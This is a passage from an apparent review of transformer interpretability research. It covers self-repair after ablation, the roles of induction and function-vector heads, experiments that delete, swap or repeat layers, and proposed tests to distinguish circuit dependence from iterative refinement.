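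Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation sometimes reduced the residual stream's norm so much that the correct token's logit rose.

Across models, they estimated that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They call this figure directional, meaning it shows that normalisation matters but not exactly how much. It covers only the tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to interpret. With the cap, they note, 30% could also mean that normalisation offsets more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens. Elsewhere, they describe the 30%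 as a share of the repair instead of the direct effect, and the two can differ widely. In the example above, normalisation offsets 57% of the direct effect but produces all the repair.

This kind of repair couldn't occur in the versions of GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues converted to fixed scalings.

### Repair from erasure

Late MLPs that lower the top answer's logit cause repair in a similar way to copy-suppressing heads. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. If we ablate the first component, the second has nothing to erase and adds 0. The logit therefore falls by 0.3x, although the first component's direct effect was x, so the repair is 0.7x.

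They traced much of this erasure to a small number of neurons. In Llama-7B, the last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet in more than 40% of cases a single neuron offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to repair usually had a negative direct effect in the original run and a less negative one after the ablation, which is consistent with erasure. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and none was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

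Later work suggests that erasure is common in ordinary processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the writes of adjacent layers in seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), these writes had an average cosine of about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers, so each layer partly reverses the one before it. Writes from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions.

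The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. When Patrawala and colleagues paired real outputs of neighbouring layers at random, a typical case of reversal lay about three standard deviations below the average for those pairs. The pattern also developed only later in training. But it did not appear in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the early research on self-repair used GPT-2, so those results may not describe newer models well.

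Patrawala and colleagues also estimated how a layer in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a small increase in what the previous layer wrote. Among the 50 directions that made up the largest part of that write, the next layer cancelled the increase completely in many and amplified it by about half in others. Where a layer cancels the previous write completely, removing that write makes almost no difference to the stream one layer later. In an ablation, those directions would appear almost perfectly repaired, even if no other component had taken over the removed component's function.

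### Does repair show that layers refine an estimate?

Rushing and Nanda argue that repair is unsurprising if transformers refine their predictions gradually. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying, and several later heads can copy it. The first of these heads to read the signal copies the name and probably writes a signal that the task is complete, so the others do not copy it too. If we ablate that first head, the original signal is still in the stream, and the next capable head copies the name instead.

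They support this idea with an experiment on single heads. They ran GPT-2 medium on a text, recorded a head's output, and ran the text again with this output already added to the stream that the head reads. The more of its own output they added, the less head 1 in layer 21 contributed to the correct logit. They call such a head self-repressing, and suggest that it writes a signal that its task is no longer needed. Other heads contributed more when they read their own output, and some showed a mixture of both. However, adding any long vector makes the rest of the stream smaller after normalisation. Repeating the experiment with a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction would show how much of the decrease comes from this.

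The backups for the name mover heads also copy names in ordinary text, so their ability to do so doesn't depend on another head being missing. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the stream that the backups read with the one that the name movers read, the backups began to copy names. As they point out, this is the same as zero-ablating every component in between. The earlier stream therefore already contains what the backups need, but the experiment doesn't show whether they normally stay inactive because the prediction is already good or because the name movers write a specific signal that stops them.

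The size of a repair can't settle this either. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit. Three quite different later components would each produce a repair of 0.7 if we ablated that head:

| What the later component does | Its write before and after the ablation | Sum of both writes before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Erases 70% of what the head wrote | −0.7, then 0 | 0.3, then 0 |
| Writes 0.7 only if the head's write is missing | 0, then 0.7 | 1, then 0.7 |
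| Closes 70% of the gap to a target of 2 | 0.7, then 1.4 | 1.7, then 1.4 |

In each case the sum falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Only the component that closes the gap is refining an estimate, because what it writes depends on how far the stream is from the target. The component that writes when something is missing depends on a particular earlier head. This fits the circuit reading, although here the earlier head's output turns the later component off.

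Much of the known repair doesn't involve refinement of this kind. Normalisation rescales the stream without writing anything new to it. The erasing neurons mostly make a smaller negative contribution, as the eraser in the table does. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that many cases of repair may be side effects of putting a model into a state that no real text would produce.

Backup heads are a better candidate, because they push towards the correct name once the name movers are gone. If they did this by reading the current prediction, they should respond to the part of the name movers' output that points along the unembedding vector of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues removed this part from what the backups read, and it made little difference for most of them, so they were responding mainly to something else in the output. This could be the "task complete" signal that Rushing and Nanda propose,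 but that would be a message from one head to another, not an estimate of the next token.

The strongest case for refinement may be the pair of copy-suppressing heads. When McDougall and colleagues removed the earlier head's output from the later head's input but left it in the final stream, the later head suppressed the copied word as if nothing had lowered it yet. The model then lowered that word too much, and its loss rose. Up to about half of the earlier head's indirect effect on the loss passed through this route, though controlling for the route did little to change how far the model's predictions moved overall. The later head is a specialised component that performs a step of refinement, since it reads a prediction and corrects it less if another head has already done so.

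Patrawala and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole layers. They scaled one layer's write by factors from 0 to 2 in the next layer's input. The next layer's opposition to the write grew roughly linearly with the factor. At a factor of 0, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing write, especially early in the network. A layer that only erased would have stopped opposing the write but wouldn't have replaced it.

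The researchers' interpretation is that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. They did not test this directly, and they warn that removing a layer's entire output puts the model in an unusual state. Their measurements also concern directions in the stream, so they don't show that either layer's output improves the prediction.

### Heads that seem to have no substitutes

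Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against their own hypothesis. They report anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads did not seem to be repaired. They suggest that the tasks these heads perform may be so basic that the model always uses dedicated heads for them. They also mention the S-inhibition heads as part of a circuit that may be too complex for several layers to duplicate.

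A simpler explanation is that a replacement must act before later components use the missing information. When a name mover is missing, any later head can write the name before the final layer. When a previous-token head is missing, another head has to supply the information before the induction head reads it. Replacements for the S-inhibition heads would likewise have to act before the name movers in layers 9 and 10. Heads near the output could therefore have more possible substitutes even if the model is equally redundant at every depth.

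Rushing and Nanda's measure is also unsuitable for previous-token heads. Such a head has almost no direct effect at the position where the induction head makes its prediction. If another head replaced it perfectly, the logit wouldn't change and the measured self-repair would be 0 − 0 = 0. If nothing replaced it, the logit would fall and the measure would be negative, which Rushing and Nanda classify as downstream breakage. Detecting repair would require measuring whether the induction head still attends to the right position. McGrath and colleagues raised the same issue when they asked whether the Hydra effect restores only the logits or also the information that later layers use. The measure works as intended for induction heads, which have a direct effect.

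### Removing induction heads from language models

Ablation studies of induction heads usually report the effect on in-context learning as a whole. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that the effects of ablating different heads do not simply add up. Removing most of the heads that were not induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They explained that the model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. Damaging its general knowledge makes the context matter for more tokens, so their in-context learning score rises even though the model has got worse.

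Crosbie and Shutova found that removing a small share of a model's induction heads reduced the benefit of including a few examples in the prompt by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks (cited in Sabry and Belz, 2025, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*).

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that much of this effect comes from a different kind of head, the function-vector head, which carries information about which task the examples demonstrate. To identify these heads, they record each head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as capitalising a word. They then insert that average into prompts whose example answers they have shuffled, and measure how much it raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

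In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores hardly overlapped with the 2% with the highest function-vector scores, and in seven of the models they didn't overlap at all. But function-vector heads typically scored higher for induction than 90 to 95% of all heads, so removing the top induction heads could also remove heads that matter for another reason.

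Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by mean-ablating the top heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

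The result was the opposite on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Induction heads can therefore matter for predicting ordinary text even if they contribute little to learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started training as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

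The small loss of accuracy doesn't show whether the induction heads were unnecessary or whether other heads compensated for them. The heads that Yin and Steinhardt kept also had fairly high induction scores, so some of them may have continued to perform part of the same function.

Training data can also affect how much a model depends on its strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and others on natural text plus short, repeated sequences of random tokens. The repeated sequences increased induction activity but did not consistently improve in-context learning. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer harmed in-context learning more than removing random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that the other models had spread induction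 over more heads, so losing the strongest ones mattered less.

Self-repair requires a later component to change what it writes to the residual stream after a head is ablated. This differs from spreading a job over several heads. In the small model that Singh and colleagues studied, the remaining induction heads were enough because they were already writing the answer before the ablation. A model's accuracy after an ablation could be the same in either case.

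## Does the order of the layers matter, and can one block be repeated?

The order of the layers matters most at the beginning of a language model and much less in the middle. Researchers can delete a middle layer, or swap it with its neighbour, and most of the model's next-token predictions stay the same. This would be true if nearby layers re-estimate the same quantity (the interchangeability claim), but it would also be true if they do unrelated jobs that can happen in any order.

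Experiments of this kind began with image networks. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted single blocks from trained ResNets and found that most deletions hardly affected accuracy. They attributed this to the many routes through the network. Information can either pass through each block or bypass it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Deleting one block closes half of them, which leaves 2,048 of the 4,096 routes in a 12-block network.

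### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran similar tests on eight language models, four GPT-2 and four Pythia, without retraining them. The models had 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. To delete a layer, they passed the stream straight to the next one, which is equivalent to zero-ablating all the layer's heads and its MLP at once. To swap two adjacent layers, they ran them in reverse order. They did this at every depth and compared the altered model's predictions with the intact model's on a million tokens of varied text.

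The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, and *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version published in 2025, gives the same range. This range measures agreement with the intact model, so a changed prediction isn't necessarily worse. It can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping that layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Scores on three standard benchmarks followed the same pattern.

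Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. It moves the stream from the directions that the embedding uses to those that the rest of the network uses, and without it the later layers receive an unfamiliar input. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the stream vary together at different layers. The patterns drifted apart gradually as the distance between layers grew, but often changed sharply at the final layer. This may help explain why the ends of the network are more fragile than the middle, since a middle layer that moves by one place still receives roughly its usual kind of input, while a layer at the end may not.

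In the middle layers, swaps did less damage than deletions, as other researchers had found in vision transformers. The algebra shows why one might expect this. Let F and G be two neighbouring layers and h the stream before them. In the normal order, the stream afterwards is

h + F(h) + G(h + F(h)),

and in the swapped order it is

h + G(h) + F(h + G(h)).

If neither layer's write depends on the other's, both orders give h + F(h) + G(h), so swapping the layers changes nothing. Deleting F leaves only h + G(h), so the model loses F's write even if no other layer was reading it.

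Lad and colleagues take the result as a sign that some layers' operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, though they say this needs more experiments. However, two layers can commute without estimating the same thing. Suppose one layer writes whether the subject of a sentence is plural and the next writes which language the text is in. Swapping them does no harm because neither reads what the other wrote, but neither could replace the other. The small effect of swapping layers is therefore weak evidence that they can replace one another. Deleting a layer is a better test because it shows whether the remaining layers still work well without that layer's contribution.

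Patrawala and colleagues found that in some newer models, each layer partly reverses the one before it. Swapping layers in GPT-2 may therefore make neighbouring layers look more independent than they are in those models.

### Why these experiments barely test dependence

Swapping two neighbouring layers reverses the order of only that pair, which is one of 66 pairs of layers in GPT-2 small and one of 1,128 in GPT-2 XL. The swap puts an induction head before its previous-token head only if those two heads are in the swapped layers.

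Deleting a layer tests dependence more directly because it removes everything the layer writes, including the output of any previous-token head. But the results are averages over all tokens, so a model could lose a circuit that few tokens need and still keep 95% of its predictions.

The damage is larger than "72–95%" may suggest, since between 50,000 and 280,000 top predictions would change over a million tokens. The average doesn't show whether these were close calls that any disturbance might change, or predictions that needed something only the deleted layer could supply. Lad and colleagues write that it remains unclear how specialised circuits fit together with gradual refinement.

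Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, reviewed earlier work on skipping, swapping and parallelising layers and reported that models were robust to these changes, with the notable exception of mathematical tasks. For example, Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but performance on mathematics suffered. We would expect this from the dependence claim if solving a mathematical problem means computing one result and then using it to compute another.

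But mathematical answers also tend to be longer. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, while a worked solution may run to 100 tokens or more. If a deletion changed each token independently with a probability of 5%, a 100-token solution would have a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of staying the same. This exaggerates the problem because many changed tokens would be harmless, but accuracy on mathematics could still fall more than on other tasks even if mathematics used no more layers in sequence. Problems that take several steps but have one-token answers would help separate the two explanations.

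### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues used their results, together with measurements on 16 models from five families, to divide a language model's layers into four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features that describe meaning in context | Word meaning is easiest to read from the middle layers |
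| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what the prediction no longer needs | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common |

Head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B is an example of a specialised component in the first stage. It moves information from the earlier pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece. It attends most strongly to the first piece, and it doesn't behave this way on tokens that don't form a word.

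Lad and colleagues identified the neurons in the last two stages by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a small set of tokens and has little effect on the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a small set. Prediction neurons begin to appear about halfway through the models and become more common with depth until the last few layers, where suppression neurons outnumber them.

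This account uses both readings. Within a stage, several components contribute to the same result, so losing one layer does limited damage. The order of the stages matters because a model can't build features of a word before it has put the word together. Layers would then be interchangeable only within a stage, much as Greff and colleagues limited their claim about ResNets to blocks within a group.

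The evidence for the second stage is the weakest. Lad and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the stream to judge whether a word like "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but at not much more than 60% on a two-choice question. They also inferred that the middle layers make little progress towards predicting the next token, because the logit lens gives a very uncertain prediction there. But Lombardo and colleagues showed that the tuned lens can recover information about the output much earlier.

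Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that a layer may belong to more than one stage, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Their preprint called the stages a framework, but the published abstract calls them a hypothesis (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

### Running a trained layer twice

If each layer improves an estimate, running some layers a second time should improve it further. Lad and colleagues tried this with blocks of five layers, running each layer twice in a row. Repeating a block from the second half of the model made the final prediction more certain, concentrating probability on fewer tokens. Models that repeated layers at about 80–90% of their depth also did better on benchmarks.

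A model can become more certain without becoming better at prediction. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits changes these to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 without changing the order of the tokens or adding any information about the text. Running a late layer twice would have this effect if the layer simply strengthened whichever token was already ahead. The better benchmark scores are therefore the more important result, and Lad and colleagues think they probably come from the same sharpening.

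In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2025), Sun, Pickett and colleagues skipped, reordered and repeated the layers of trained language models. According to the summary in *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), the middle layers share a way of representing information, and a model can lose some of them without catastrophic failure, but repeating a single layer severely degrades performance.

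Lad and colleagues kept all the original layers and ran a few of them again. Sun and colleagues replaced the layers around one middle layer with copies of it, so the model lost everything the replaced layers would have written. If the middle layers all re-estimated the same quantity, the copies should have worked almost as well as the originals. They failed, which suggests that the middle layers can read the same stream but write different things to it.

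Sun and colleagues' reordering is also a harder test than swapping adjacent layers. A random shuffle reverses the order of half of all pairs of layers on average, so it should break many more dependencies. Models can still work after some shuffling, which is better evidence that layers are independent than an adjacent swap can provide, though mathematics was again an exception.

### Skipping a layer and measuring the later ones

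All these experiments look at the model's final predictions. To test dependence, one can instead remove a layer and measure how much the later layers' writes change. Csordás and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly with ten school-level mathematics problems. If u is what a later layer writes normally and u′ is what it writes when an earlier layer is missing, they calculated

|u − u′| / |u|,

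where the bars stand for the length of a vector. They then took the largest value over all positions and problems, because a later layer might need an earlier one only on rare occasions. This avoids the averaging that hides rare circuits, at the cost of letting one unusual token determine the result.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers wrote to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, even though these layers were about as important for the model's output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half performs important but mostly independent computations.

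They also skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the change only at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Nearly everything that later tokens take from earlier ones must therefore come from the first half. A previous-token head is useful only because a later position reads what it wrote, so this suggests that the useful ones are in the first half.

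In a third version, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread. Most pairs of layers showed little effect at later positions, but a few scattered pairs, some far apart in the network, showed larger effects. They interpret these as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads. The measurement covers whole layers, so it can't show which heads are responsible. Still, the results fit the dependence claim, which predicts that particular later layers rely on particular earlier ones.

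Csordás and colleagues also found that, near the middle of the model, the layers' writes became much shorter relative to the length of the stream, especially those of the attention layers, and grew again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream gets longer as writes accumulate. If every write had a length of 1 and they were all perpendicular, the stream would have a length of √ℓ after ℓ layers. A write would then fall from about 22% of the stream's length at layer 20 to 11% at layer 80, which is too gradual to explain a sharp drop.

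The direction of the writes changed at the same point. For much of the first half, the writes pointed partly against the existing stream, which suggests the layers were erasing information. In the second half, they pointed partly along it, which suggests the layers were strengthening what was already there. Predictions decoded with the logit lens also began to approach the final output at about this depth.

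Csordás and colleagues therefore describe the second half as refining the output distribution. This supports the convergence claim but fits less well with the idea that layers correct a shared estimate. In the earlier three-layer example, each layer halves the gap between a logit and its target of 4, so the layers write 2, 1 and 0.5. If we skip the first, the second writes 2 instead of 1, a change of 100%. Layers that correct one another should change their output a lot when an earlier one is skipped, but the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B mostly did not. They behave more like layers that make largely independent contributions, which the model adds up.

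This is hard to reconcile with Patrawala and colleagues' finding that each layer in Llama 3.1 8B partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. However, the studies used different measures and models of different sizes, and a layer could respond to its immediate neighbours while being independent of more distant layers.

The division between the halves also appears outside text models. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, applied the layer-skipping method to seven families of protein models, which learn to predict amino acids instead of words. In most of them, skipping a late layer had little effect on later computation at other positions. In the ESM2 family, the pattern became stronger as the models grew from 35 million to 15 billion parameters. ESM3 was a partial exception, because its least influential layers were mainly at the beginning.

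### Do harder problems use more layers?

When a model solves a problem in dependent steps, each step uses the result of an earlier one. Within a single prediction, only later layers can use a result that an earlier layer has computed. The model should therefore make more use of its later layers on problems with more steps.

Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score. If e_ℓ is the influence that skipping layer ℓ has on later positions, the score is the average layer number weighted by influence:

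d = Σ ℓ·e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ.

They calculated this score for questions that require different numbers of facts and for mathematics problems at different levels of difficulty, with 20 examples of each. The score did not rise with difficulty. In individual examples, they also replaced the stream at one token with an average to find the last layer at which the model still needed that token. In arithmetic, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model, and the later steps of a calculation didn't use later layers than the first step.

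Csordás and colleagues then asked whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't. They trained linear maps to predict the stream at each layer of Qwen2.5 14B from the stream at each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the stream a third of the way through the small model best predicted the stream a third of the way through the large one. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more and smaller steps.

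The result is evidence against the idea that the extra layers are a new stage added at the end. But it doesn't show whether the shared computation is refinement, because two models that carried out the same specialised steps in the same order would also match best at the same relative depth.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, reached a somewhat different conclusion with a more controlled task. They gave pretrained models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters short stories about family relationships and had them complete a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The difficulty depends on how many relationships the model has to combine. Every answer is a single token, so differences in answer length can't affect the results.

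In most of the smaller models, the logit lens began to show the right kind of answer at the same layer however hard the story was. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it did so several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models adapt their use of depth.

They also traced how information moves between tokens. They changed one relationship in a story, restored the original stream at one position and layer, and checked whether the model's original answer came back. If restoring the stream at the changed word no longer recovers the answer after some layer, the information has already moved to other tokens by then. In longer chains, the information tended to move in earlier layers, and the models generally used more layers to combine it.

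This could explain why the depth score stayed flat. The score rises when a model relies more on its later layers. If harder problems make the model start earlier, the extra layers lower the average. For example, a computation spread evenly over layers 10 to 20 has an average layer of 15, while one spread over layers 8 to 20 has an average of 14. The harder problem would use two more layers but score lower. Csordás and colleagues also averaged over all the tokens of an answer, many of which may need little computation.

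Fine-tuning made the pattern clearer. When Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task without trying to preserve their general language ability, the models used more layers to combine longer chains and reached plausible answers earlier for easy ones. When the training preserved that ability, the models started combining information earlier for longer chains but didn't reach plausible answers earlier for easy ones. Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary training on text seems to produce this only weakly.

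Curth and colleagues' results also complicate the proposed sharpening stage. In almost all the models, predictions on their task became more certain for a while and then less certain in the final layers. The most extreme case was Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. On stories with ten relationships, the logit lens found the correct answer up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers, but only 10% at the last one, where the top token was often a blank line. The researchers suspect this is partly because they did not use the model's intended prompt format. Either way, the last layers can do something other than sharpen an answer already in the stream.

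### Training one block to run many times

Repeating a layer of an ordinary model uses the layer in a way it wasn't trained for. A looped transformer runs one block of weights several times from the start of training, so the block can learn to work under repetition.

Balef and colleagues tested this with models that read a table of labelled examples, such as patients with and without a disease, and predict the labels of new rows. Order carries no meaning in such a table, and each labelled row already pairs its values with a label, so the task needs no equivalent of a previous-token head to identify what came immediately before.

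They first examined six existing models on 49 classification tasks. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late one did little. Repeating certain layers slightly improved two of the models, LimiX-16M and the first version of TabPFN. But all six models were generally sensitive to swapping layers, more so than language models. Balef and colleagues suggest that some layers may have adapted to each other during training, or that a swap is harder to recover from because it disturbs two layers at once.

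The looped experiment compared three trained versions of a small table model: one with six different layers, one with a single layer run once, and one with a single layer run up to six times. The single layer run once did clearly worse than the other two. The looped version performed almost identically to the six-layer model, with the same amount of computation and only 20% of the parameters. On this task, then, the six-layer model gains almost nothing from having different weights in each layer.

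Balef and colleagues see this as support for refinement by repeated steps. The comparison is well controlled because it separates the number of steps from the number of parameters. It shows that a repeated block is sufficient, but not that an ordinary six-layer model applies the same operation at every layer. The sensitivity to swaps is a reason for caution here, because layers trained separately can become hard to exchange even when one shared layer could have replaced them all. The experiment was also small, and the looped model performed worse than the best models for tabular data.

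Shared layers have given mixed results on mathematics. Csordás and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with MoEUT, a design that shares weights across layers and, for each token, selects which parts of the shared weights to use. They trained both from scratch on generated mathematics problems, with 244 million parameters each. In the few examples they examined, all the models used more layers for later steps of a calculation, and MoEUT did so more clearly. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, accuracy depended on whether the model also had to learn to predict the text of the questions:

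| Model | Learns to predict questions and answers | Learns to predict answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

The shared-layer model was therefore worse under one training objective and considerably better under the other. It can also use different parts of its weights on different passes, so it isn't a pure case of repeating one operation.

Researchers have also built looped language models. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds loops to models trained without them. Balef and colleagues cite this work as a possible way to replace groups of similar layers with one shared layer.

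A repeated block can have specialised heads, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. Suppose a block contains a previous-token head and an induction head in the same attention layer, and the model runs it twice on a text with "Mrs Dursley" followed later by "Mrs". In the first pass, the previous-token head writes "preceded by Mrs" at the position of "Dursley". The induction head finds no match because it reads the stream before this information is added. In the second pass, it finds the match, attends to "Dursley" and raises that word's logit. An ordinary one-layer model can't do this because it runs the layer only once.

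Both passes use the same weights, so swapping them changes nothing. But induction needs two passes, because the second depends on the first, so deleting either one prevents it. With six passes, the induction head can write in any of the last five, and it can still write in four after any one pass is deleted. A looped model could therefore tolerate the loss of a pass while relying completely on information that one head writes and another reads.

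A block that makes a similar small correction on every pass could also produce the same accuracy. Performance and parameter counts aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because they don't show what each head writes on each pass or which earlier writes it depends on.

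## Which experiments would tell the two readings apart?

Only the dependence and interchangeability claims predict opposite results for the same experiment. If an induction head depends on what one earlier head wrote, it should stop copying when that output is missing or late. If nearby layers re-estimate the same quantity, other layers should make up for the loss, so copying should continue. The specialisation, convergence and descent claims are compatible with either result. Balef and colleagues call the circuit and iterative-inference hypotheses "non-competing", which is true except for the dependence and interchangeability claims.

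A useful test therefore has to compare the two claims on tokens where a known circuit acts, because an average over ordinary text hides the few tokens whose prediction depends on it. The usual choice is repeated random tokens, which a model can predict only by copying. Another is a pair of prompts that differ in one token. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) replaces "A B … A" with "C B … A", which keeps B, its position and the final A but removes the match. Induction heads then kept between −1% and 4% of their direct effect on B's logit, while other copying heads kept 7–26%. Comparing the two prompts separates copying that relies on the match from other copying.

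### Six tests

| Test | Measure | Dependence predicts | Interchangeability predicts | Main confounder | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the induction head before its previous-token head | Loss on repeated random tokens and on ordinary text, scored separately | Copying fails, ordinary text suffers little | Little change in either | Any reordering disturbs the stream | Reverse as many pairs of layers, but not this one |
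| 2. Cut only the path from the previous-token head to the induction head's key | Logit of the correct token, and what later heads add to it | The copy stays lost | Later heads restore it | Later heads may use the same write, and LayerNorm rescales the rest | Cut their paths too, freeze LayerNorm, cut a matched path |
| 3. Run the induction head on the stream of nearby layers | Attention to the correct token | The head works only on streams that contain the earlier write | The head gets gradually worse with distance | Layers encode information in different directions | Add the missing write to an early stream |
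| 4. Add the head's output to its own input | Change in its direct effect | Little change | The effect shrinks, because the answer is already there | A longer stream weakens everything else in it | Add other vectors of the same length |
| 5. Find the largest single write for each token | Its share of the correct logit's gain | One write dominates where the circuit acts | Neighbouring layers have similar shares | Late layers may only translate an earlier result | Ablate the component with the largest share |
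| 6. Compare two gradients for each head | Alignment through later layers and straight through the unembedding | The previous-token head is aligned only through later layers | Both routes agree | Gradients vanish when attention is nearly certain | Average the gradient over partial ablations |

All six experiments are proposals, although researchers have run similar versions of most of them. The first three directly test predictions on which the two readings disagree. The other three give weaker evidence, because their results also depend on how specialised a head is or how its write affects the loss.

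### Running the induction head too early

GPT-2 small is a convenient model for the reordering test. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored how strongly each component's weights allow it to read what each earlier component writes. If R is the reader's matrix and W the writer's, the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖·‖W‖),

where the bars stand for the size of a matrix. For unrelated directions, C² averages 1/768 in this model, one divided by the width of the stream. Head 11 in layer 4 (counting from 0), which attends to the previous token, had the strongest link to the keys of all five induction heads. The score shows which links the weights permit, but not how much the model uses them.

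Swapping layers 4 and 5 would put only layer 5's induction heads ahead of this head, and GPT-2 small also has induction heads in layers 6 and 7. A better test would move layer 4 to just after layer 7, which reverses its order with layers 5, 6 and 7. Moving layer 8 to just before layer 5 would serve as a control, because it also reverses three pairs of layers but keeps layer 4 before all the induction heads. If the dependence claim is right, moving layer 4 should reduce copying much more than moving layer 8.

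A less disruptive version would run layers 4 to 7 in parallel, so that all four read the same stream. Layer 4 would receive its normal input, and the others would miss only the output of earlier layers in the group. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) ran layers 17 to 27 of a 32-layer model in parallel, and perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose by only 3.1 points. Running consecutive pairs in parallel also did little damage, but triplets worked less well. These results concern general text, so they don't show whether copying still worked.

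*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) shows why it is useful to score copying separately. The researchers intervened on directions of the stream that the unembedding largely ignores, and tested the models on 128 sequences of 64 random tokens, each repeated once. In Qwen3-8B, interventions starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20 reduced copying accuracy almost to zero, while a matched intervention on other directions left it mostly intact. On four collections of ordinary text, the loss stayed close to normal for most groups of layers. This suggests that copying relies on information that hardly appears in the decoded prediction, which fits the circuit reading better than the view that the stream is mostly an estimate.

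Reordering tests the dependence claim better than it tests interchangeability, because swapping two layers is also harmless when they do unrelated jobs. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping two layers with overwriting one with a copy of the other, which tests whether the copied layer can do the other's job. In GPT-2 Medium, overwriting changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.10 nats for 98 of 276 pairs of layers. For the best pair, the average was 0.036 nats but the largest value was 0.25, so even these layers were not equivalent on every prompt.

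Among newer models, overwriting changed predictions by less than 0.05 for 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, but by at least 0.10 for every pair in Qwen3-8B. Swapping did less damage than overwriting in every model, and in two Pythia models this gap grew during training. A full test of interchangeability should therefore overwrite layers as well as reorder them, and repeat both on the tokens that need copying, which Garcia did not score separately.

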